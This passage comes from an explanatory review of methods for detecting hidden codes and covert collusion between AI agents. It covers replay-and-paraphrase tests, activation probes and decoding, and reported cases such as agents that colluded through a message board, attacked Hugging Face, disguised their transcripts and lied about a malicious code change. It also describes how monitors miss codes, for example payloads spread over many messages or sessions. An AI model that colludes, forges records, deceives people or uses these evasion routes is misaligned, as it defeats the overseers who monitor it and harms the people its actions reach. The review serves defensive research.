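½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the frequencies of each possible action a. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of decisions have nothing in common. Suppose a seller lowers its price in all five replays of the original message but in only one of five replays of the reworded one, and otherwise holds it. The distance is 0.8. Some of that may be chance, so the monitor replays the original five more times. If the seller lowers its price in four of them, chance accounts for 0.2 and the reaction is 0.6. The test score is the receiver's reaction minus the outsider's.

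Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the model DeepSeek v4-flash. Each market lasted ten hours, and each seller could send the others one message an hour. In the markets with a code, one seller's message began with S to tell its partner to hold its price, or with L to tell it to lower it. The researcher replayed 40 decisions for each row of this table:

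| Market | Test score | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated plans | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with stated plans that agree with it | 0.48 | 9 of 10, together with the next row |
| Code, with stated plans that contradict it | 0.53 | |

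The scores separate markets with a code from markets without one, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. In the main comparison, the whole effect came from the partner, and rewording the message hardly changed the outsider's decisions.

The monitor that read the messages did much worse. Given only the coding seller's messages, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, even where the seller announced its pricing plans. Given everyone's messages, it flagged 44 of the 50, including nine of the ten in which nobody had instructions to collude. Those flags had some basis, because some of the other sellers had been talking openly about minimum prices. But the monitor never identified the pair with the code, and it flagged the fewest markets in the group where the code was the pair's only signal.

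The outsider raised its price in 89% of the replays of unchanged messages, which is a possible weakness because it left the outsider little room to react to anything. Denamganaï therefore also measured each seller's decisions against its own usual price. On this measure, the scores were 0.39 to 0.64 with a code and −0.05 to 0.05 without one, so the conclusion holds. The outsider also reacted slightly to openly stated plans, which suggests it wasn't ignoring the messages.

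The code in this test was easy to detect, though. The sender followed a script, the receiver had the code in its instructions, and neither accounted for the possibility that its decisions would be replayed. The code also depended on a first letter, which almost any paraphrase changes. The incident reports of Dineen and colleagues suggest that the method could also work on codes that agents develop themselves, although nobody has yet run the full test on such a code. Rewriting those reports sharply reduced the receiver's accuracy, and a fresh copy could hardly read them.

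A test that rewords the message cannot detect codes carried in its meaning, because they survive the rewording. Neither model changes its decision, so the score is zero however closely the receiver follows the code. The steganographic gap can in principle detect such a code, because it compares what the two readers gain from the original text.

A convention in both models' weights would also lower the score, because the outsider would react to it too. Denamganaï suggests repeating the test with different outsiders. If the score rises when the outsider comes from another developer, the code probably depends on shared weights. If the score disappears when the outsider gets a summary of the pair's past exchanges, the code probably depends on their history.

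### A signal spread over many messages

In these markets, rewording one message erased a complete instruction. Rewording one message would reveal much less about a code that builds up slowly. For example, the sender that leans 55 to 45 towards one of two synonyms could be paired with a receiver that acts on the majority of about 400 choices. Rewording a message that contains one of those choices can change the decision only if the others are evenly split, which happens about 0.5% of the time.

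That effect is less than a hundredth of the 0.59 that Denamganaï measured. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of replays, so finding the smaller effect would take more than ten thousand times as many replays.

The monitor could reword the whole history at once, which Denamganaï leaves for future work. This would bring the effect back, because the receiver could only guess. But each decision would require logs of all 400 choices. If the sender makes 20 choices a day, each decision would span 20 days, and a sample of 40 decisions would cover more than two years. The monitor might also have to edit the receiver's notes, in case the receiver had been keeping a count there.

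According to Rose and colleagues, a monitor should look for the single most suspicious moment if agents collude rarely but conspicuously, and add up the evidence over time if the signal is weak and constant. They describe a running test that starts with a total of 1. After each observation, the monitor multiplies the total by how much more likely the observation would be with collusion than without it. If the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches 100, honest agents have at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, however long the test runs.

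Such a test can still be slow. If the sender picks one of two synonyms 55% of the time, the test's score would take about 920 choices on average to reach 100, even if the monitor knew which synonym the sender favoured. Rose and colleagues have not yet tried the running test on a large scale.

### Reading the activations

A monitor with access to the model's internals can check for a hidden code before the receiver acts. As a model reads and writes, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far and influence what comes next. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. Researchers had already used probes to detect lying in single models, and Rose and colleagues applied them to groups of models.

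Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with committees of four agents that discuss and vote on a choice in 50 scenarios, in fields such as medicine, law and finance. In half the runs, some agents have a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push for a particular option. The probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and the researchers tried several ways of combining the scores. One takes the highest of the four, and another compares the top two with the bottom two.

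The probes were trained only on the committees, then tested on the blackjack games in which agents signalled through table talk. For each of the four open models tested, the best method ranked a cheating game above an honest one at least 99% of the time. Other kinds of collusion, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a stock price, were harder to detect. For these, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of the colluding groups at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The best method also varied with the model and the task, so an operator wouldn't know in advance which to use.

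The colluders in all of these runs had instructions to collude. To study collusion without such instructions, Rose and colleagues used pairs of agents that check each other's work. A software fault prevented the agents from sending enough of the work to check, but they approved it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. A model that read the agents' explanations found that they had stated the coordination in only two of those rounds. The best of five detection methods ranked a collusive round above an honest one 73% of the time, the next best 64%, and the other three about 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers add that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement without meaning to collude, so the labels marking rounds as collusive are uncertain.

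### Instruction or decision?

The probe may have scored highly on NARCBench by recognising the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself, since every colluder had that instruction and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 simulated code reviews, mostly with the open model Qwen3-14B.

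The published type of probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers, ranking the colluder higher 46% of the time. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups almost perfectly. But when they removed the instruction from the model's input and scored the same replies again, the probe ranked the colluder higher only 61% of the time. It also flagged 59% of the groups that had the instruction but never acted on it.

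Some earlier results had a simpler flaw because monitors scored discussions after the vote, when the votes themselves can reveal the colluders. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option ranks successful collusion above honest discussion 99% of the time, but it detects nothing before the vote. Comparisons with monitors that read the discussion can also mislead. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so those monitors had very little to detect.

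The activations contain some trace of the agent's decision. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. With the instruction removed, the probe ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time. A version with more honest examples caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a 1% false alarm rate. That could help decide which conversations to investigate, but it would miss more than half of the attempts.

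Their last experiment is closer to a code that training has built into a model. They fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, and no prompt mentioned collusion. These agents voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, while otherwise similar agents never did. The instruction-reading probe ranked the fine-tuned agents above agents trained on honest replies 99.5% of the time. But with the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% of the groups trained on honest replies and 28% of those with unmodified weights. An operator would have to reset the threshold for each new setting, using examples known to be honest.

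Both kinds of probe respond to an agent's goal of colluding, however it communicates, rather than to the code itself. This helps when the monitor doesn't know where in the text a hidden message might be. But it may be a serious weakness against agents like those of Dineen and colleagues, which could have arrived at a code by repeating whatever scored well. The probes' reliance on a goal also makes the blackjack result less impressive, because the cheating agents' prompts gave them a secret role and an agreed plan. Mohsin and Rahman did not repeat that game with agents that refused to cheat.

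Agents that know about the probe are harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman told the colluders that a monitor was reading their internal state and asked them to evade it, the share caught fell from 87% to 55%. Most of this decline came from a general drop in the probe's scores, which resetting the threshold largely corrected. Agents trained against the probe might evade it better, but Mohsin and Rahman did not test this.

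### Recovering the hidden text

A probe can detect that agents are hiding something, but it doesn't reveal what. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried to recover encoded reasoning without knowing the code. They fine-tuned an open reasoning model to reason in ROT13 and answer in English. The test problems, such as finding the capital of the state where the US president of 1905 was born, required two intermediate steps.

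Researchers used a technique called the logit lens to look inside a model that was writing in cipher. A model processes text in a series of layers and normally turns its activations into a prediction of the next word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer's activations to see which word they would predict. In the middle and later layers, this was often the plain English version of the word the model was about to write in cipher.

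Fang and Marks collected these words across the whole chain of thought, removed repetitions and kept only the confident predictions. For the question about the president, the fragments included "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany". A small model then turned the fragments into readable paragraphs. A larger model compared these paragraphs with the true reasoning and rated them well above the undecoded text.

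This is encouraging, but the cipher suited the method. The model had learned it from translations of its own English reasoning, so its internal processing may have stayed close to English. Fang and Marks warn that a code that arose during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely. ROT13 is also obvious to any monitor with access to the text, and one line of code can decode it.

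The logit lens may not reveal a synonym code. If an agent writes "begin" to show that the budget is spent, the lens may show only "begin". A probe for an exhausted budget wouldn't settle the matter either, because the sender legitimately knows the budget is spent and may represent that fact without leaking it. Probing the receiver would probably work better. If its activations began to represent a fact that nobody had openly told it, that would be evidence of a leak. Fang and Marks found that probes for a particular person or state responded most strongly where the encoded text discussed them, which makes this approach plausible. However, they worked with a single model.

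### Agents from different companies

Many of these methods assume that one operator can inspect or rerun all the agents, but on a shared marketplace, each company controls only its own agents. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this situation that uses only messages, tool use and timing. In the paper's example, suppliers' agents bid for contracts, and some secretly agree on who should win each round.

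The detector would look for statistical links between the agents' outputs and the outcomes over many rounds. It might find that the phrasing of one company's bid predicts whether a competitor will win. To check that such a link isn't chance, it would shuffle the agents' identities many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a link as strong. It would combine this test with changes in word frequencies, unusual delays and patterns in tool use, and set its alarm threshold using periods when the agents were known to be honest.

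Ghanem gives placeholder results pending measurement, so there is not yet evidence that the proposed detector works. The shuffling step may also be difficult in a real market because it treats honest agents as interchangeable, and a supplier with lower costs will win more often for ordinary reasons. Ghanem includes an opponent that keeps changing its code to escape detection, and identifies spreading the payload over several sessions as an evasion that current methods largely miss.

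### What each method needs

The methods differ most in how much access they require:

| Method | What the monitor needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic gap | The receiver, a trusted comparison model, text it can replay to both, and a question with known answers | Codes about something else, or with a delayed effect |
| Partner-outsider test | Logged prompts, a paraphraser and a way to rerun the receiver's model | Codes in the meaning, or spread over many messages |
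| Training on original and paraphrased text | Many chains of thought and a base model it can train | Codes that survive paraphrasing, or that the base model can't learn |
| Activation probes | Each agent's activations and labelled examples | Collusion that differs from the examples |
| Decoding from activations | The writer's activations and the model's final layer | Codes that the model doesn't represent in plain language |
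| Statistics across a population | Messages, outcomes, timing and tool use over many rounds | Small payloads spread across sessions |

A company that runs both agents on open models could try all of these tests. If it uses closed models through another company's service, it can still replay prompts, but only the developer can read the activations. A marketplace operator may see only the traffic between agents, and would have to ask the participating companies to run the other tests.

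Even with access to the logs, a replay may not be informative. The monitor first has to check that the unchanged prompt leads to the original decision. In Denamganaï's markets, the logged action was the most frequent reply in 84% of the cases checked in the earlier runs and 92% in the later ones. Agents that search live websites or depend on a model version that is no longer available would be harder to replay. The operator also has to save the receiver's full prompts, including its private notes, before there is any reason for suspicion.

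## What has been observed in deployed and large-scale systems?

Nearly all the hidden codes described so far come from experiments designed to produce them. The evidence from elsewhere is thinner. It consists of a check on the reasoning of a commercial model, some odd vocabulary, the records of a security incident, a simulation in which agents developed slang, and a remark in an interview. None of it is a confirmed case of two AI systems hiding a message in their choice of words.

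### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic's check for encoded reasoning compares two copies of a base model, one trained on original chains of thought and the other on paraphrases of them. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger took 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of the model had reached correct answers to mathematics problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.

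The two copies solved almost the same share of problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, which suggests that encoded reasoning played no significant role in solving them.

The copies could also have scored the same because neither had learned the code, one of the weaknesses Anwar and colleagues point out. But if the code had contributed much to the performance of the model that wrote the originals, a copy that was trained on them and failed to learn it should have done much worse than that model. The copy came close, so a code it failed to learn can't have contributed much.

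A code can survive a paraphraser that makes the same swap every time. Suppose a numbered list means that an equation comes next and a bulleted list means something else. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the second copy can still learn the code with its values reversed. To break the code, the paraphraser has to use one kind of list throughout or choose between them at random. Roger also tried paraphrasing the reasoning in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, and the scores were slightly lower.

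To allow roughly for encoding that survives paraphrasing, Roger assumed that the paraphraser broke at least a fifth of the link between wording and reasoning. Encoded reasoning could then account for at most five times the measured gap between the copies, or about seven of the more than 50 percentage points of accuracy that the model gains by writing out its reasoning. A gap of five points in a later model would be much more worrying, because by the same calculation encoded reasoning could account for as many as 25 points.

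A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it, before the model can use anything hidden there. In a first attempt, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without paraphrasing. A drop in accuracy under live paraphrasing would therefore not be enough to show that the model was using a code, because the change of format could also have caused it.

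Anthropic has since used the paraphrase-and-train method on Claude Opus 4.6. Each new model needs its own check, because one training run could produce a code that another didn't. The choice of problems also matters, because a model that used hidden text only to track whether it was being tested would score just as well on a mathematics test after a paraphraser removed that text. The method also provides little evidence about messages between agents, which models learned to hide far more easily than reasoning in experiments by Schulz and colleagues.

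### Strange words in o3's reasoning

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 for deceptive behavior and found that its chains of thought used ordinary words in peculiar ways. "Disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers" appeared where a human writer would be unlikely to use them, and some passages were hard to follow.

Researchers disagree about whether these words in o3's reasoning carry meaning. They may be a habit that training never corrected. OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their reasoning, so training may have done little to make o3 write it clearly. Or the words may be a kind of shorthand that o3 reads back and uses. Anwar and colleagues considered the question open.

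Skaf and colleagues replaced the letters their model used to track a coin and found that its answers changed. A similar experiment, replacing "overshadow" with a neutral word halfway through o3's reasoning, could help show whether the reasoning depends on that word. If o3's answers got worse, the word would probably matter, but that wouldn't show that o3 was hiding anything, since people use private abbreviations in their notes without meaning to deceive anyone.

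The vocabulary would work poorly as a hidden message because it attracts attention, unlike a code based on choosing between synonyms such as "begin" and "start."

### The Hugging Face message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them wrote to one another through Artifactory, an internal store from which they installed software, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that agents had already used Artifactory to communicate in May. Fortune (2026) reports that they did so by saving notes for one another in files.

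The best evidence about the messages comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

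The messages were in abbreviated English. Agents could create folders in Artifactory and see the names of other agents' folders, so they wrote messages as folder names, with underscores in place of spaces. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas about a bug with "NO_CONSUMER", meaning that no other part of the program used the bug's output. Agents began each name with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. They also exchanged about 6,000 files, mostly in Base64, which anyone can decode.

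Newcomers picked this up quickly. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours and posted over a thousand messages. This resembles the outsider test, because a new agent had no history with the others and couldn't have read messages that depended on a private one. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. They suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Such a shared background could also support a private code, but people could work out these messages once they knew the context.

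The agents developed many conventions, all in the open. Two agents separately thought of setting up a personal mailbox. Agents came to use words such as HOLD and VETO in agreed ways to manage shared work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted public keys, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages.

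A signature proves who wrote a message and leaves the text readable. But an agent that can generate and publish a signing key can probably do the same with an encryption key. In the theory of steganography, the lack of a shared secret is one of the main obstacles for agents that nobody has set up to collude. Agents with programming tools may be able to get around this obstacle.

### Why the agents wrote plainly

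The simplest explanation is that the agents had little reason to hide what they wrote. Motwani and colleagues argue that secret collusion beats open collusion only if open collusion is penalised, and nobody was penalising these agents for what they wrote on the board. The board was hidden only in the sense that OpenAI didn't expect messages there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27 a security tool led staff to an earlier message board, and that they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

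The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer by the wrong route, so they tried to falsify the record. At least 96 transcripts contain actions that an agent disguised, though the cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests. The agents made no similar effort to disguise their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read.

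When agents needed to mislead people at Hugging Face, they sometimes simply lied. One submitted a malicious change to the company's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. A false description like this requires no shared convention between agents, because it only has to fool the reader. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of thinking about how to avoid detection by humans.

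The agents had a shared goal, a communication channel and several days to work, and they used plain messages, forged records and false descriptions. This is some evidence about what capable agents try first, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if a monitor read every message and blocked the suspicious ones, as in the incident reports of Dineen and colleagues.

### What the investigation could have missed

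A plain English message can hide a second message in its wording, and the board had a lot of room for this. The roughly 63,000 messages that weren't parts of files could have held nearly eight kilobytes at one hidden bit each. Abbreviations add more room, because an agent can shorten a word in several ways without anyone finding it odd.

The data were also incomplete in ways that matter more for hidden messages than for open ones. The investigators worked with about 1.2 million entries that began with "zz". They examined another 18.8 million that didn't, together with an OpenAI researcher, and concluded that these didn't look like intentional communication. Most seemed to be by-products of the agents' attempts to cheat. Selecting entries that look intentional is a reasonable way to find ordinary messages, but a successful hidden message wouldn't look intentional either. The investigators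 could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Incomplete transfers would explain many of the failures, and an unreadable file alone is not a sign of encryption.

Wijk and colleagues had so much text to examine that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that this approach would fail badly if the models were colluding. The investigators acknowledge the problem. They didn't catch the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have. The same model also performed best in Dineen and colleagues' experiments, where it approved its own copies' coded updates.

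The other 95% of the agents used an internal research model that the investigators couldn't run, so they couldn't replay those agents' decisions with reworded messages. OpenAI's own report adds little on this point. It quotes almost none of the models' reasoning word for word, according to the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*.

### Slang in simulated towns

Two months later, agents in simulated societies run by Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, attracted attention for being hard to understand. The agents, which run on models from several companies, hold jobs, earn money and vote. Within days they had begun to use phrases and abbreviations that nobody had given them.

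SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes an agent built on a Mistral model that told others "the ledger remembers", meaning that the town keeps a record of what everyone does and that others will look at it. Agents used the phrase more than 5,000 times, and it spread to agents that nobody had taught it to. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*.

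Much of the press called this a secret language or code, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Panic as Advanced AI Systems Develop a Chilling 'Secret' Language* (2026) also said that humans could no longer decode it, although its own summary describes shorthand, new vocabulary and shared meanings.

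"Shorthand" fits the evidence better, and the phrase about the ledger counts as jargon under the definitions used here. Agents that had never seen the phrase could pick it up from the conversation, and people could explain what it meant. It was also conspicuous, which is a disadvantage in a hidden message. The reports don't describe any fact the agents were supposed to keep from one another or any monitor they were trying to evade.

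Jargon can still defeat a monitor even if no agent is hiding anything, because an operator may be able to read every message but understand only half of them. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said that observability is not the same as understandability. Jargon also creates new places to hide information. SmarterArticles says the phrase about the ledger had become more like a stamp than a sentence. Once agents add a stock phrase out of habit, a sender can include it or leave it out without changing the ordinary message, and that choice could carry one bit of information. There is no report that Emergence's agents did this. To check, an operator could remove or add the phrase in logged messages and see whether the agents that received them responded differently from newcomers.

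### "Morse code" between models

The most striking public claim has the least supporting evidence. On December 2, 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Axios that there had been several cases of AI systems passing information to each other in a way that resembled Morse code.

The claim concerned a processor's cache rather than wording. According to IT之家's *微软苏莱曼：已发现多个AI“对暗号”案例* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, some systems left patterns in the cache that another AI could interpret. A cache is a small, fast memory that programs running on the same processor may share. One program's use of it can affect how quickly another gets its data, so a pattern of fast and slow responses can carry a message. Security researchers have long known about such channels, and a model with strong programming skills could plausibly build one.

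Paraphrasing the agents' messages would have no effect on this channel, because the signal isn't in the text. The remedy is to stop the agents from sharing hardware. Suleyman's cases are closer to the Artifactory message board than to a synonym code, because the agents would have found an unguarded place to communicate rather than given ordinary sentences a second meaning.

IT之家 names no model, test or paper, and reports that the behavior appeared after testers had deliberately put the systems under pressure. Without the instructions, we can't tell whether the models came up with the channel themselves or followed a suggestion. Further coverage, such as DonanımHaber's *Microsoft AI CEO'su* in Turkish and PlayGround.ru's *Глава Microsoft AI заявил, что ИИ общались азбукой Морзе во время тестов* in Russian, repeats the same interview, so it isn't separate confirmation. For now, the statement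 justifies asking Microsoft for the test results.

### How much an empty search proves

These cases came to light because someone noticed something odd, such as suspicious network activity or transcripts that made no sense. A good synonym code would produce neither, so the public record is likely to contain clumsy channels and visible slang even if subtler codes exist. We can't tell from that record how common the subtler codes are.

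A deliberate search that finds nothing is better evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to detect a code if one was there. Suppose one agent team in ten uses a hidden code, and a search with no false alarms has a 20% chance of catching a given code. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the team uses a code falls only from 10% to about 8%. With a 90% chance of catching a code, it would fall to about 1%.

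Searching more teams helps, but it can't fully make up for a weak method. If a perfect search of 300 randomly chosen teams finds nothing, the share of teams with a code is probably below 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/300. If the search would catch only one code in five, the limit rises to 5%. If the search can't detect a certain kind of code at all, finding nothing is no evidence that such codes are rare, even after a million teams. For example, a test based on rewording can't detect codes carried in the meaning.

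An operator could measure the search's success rate by training a few agents to use known codes, mixing their messages into normal traffic and counting how many the search finds. The measured rate would probably be too high, because planted codes tend to be cleaner than codes that agents develop. It would still be far more informative than saying that nobody has seen anything suspicious.

A search for hidden codes in a random sample of today's deployments would include many agents that have no use for one. The experiments suggest looking first at agents that trained together for a joint reward, keep a long shared history, get quick feedback and lose points for stating some useful fact openly. Finding no code among those agents would be much stronger evidence of absence than finding none among customer service bots.

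For each of these teams, the operator could replay past decisions with the messages reworded, or measure the steganographic gap, which also covers codes carried by a message's meaning. It should pool the results over many messages and use a comparison model from another developer, so that the tests don't miss a code in the agents' shared weights. Both tests require complete logs and a working copy of the model. OpenAI says that it deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the Hugging Face incident and restricted researchers' access to it, so the company would have to restore the model before anyone could run these tests on the archived messages.
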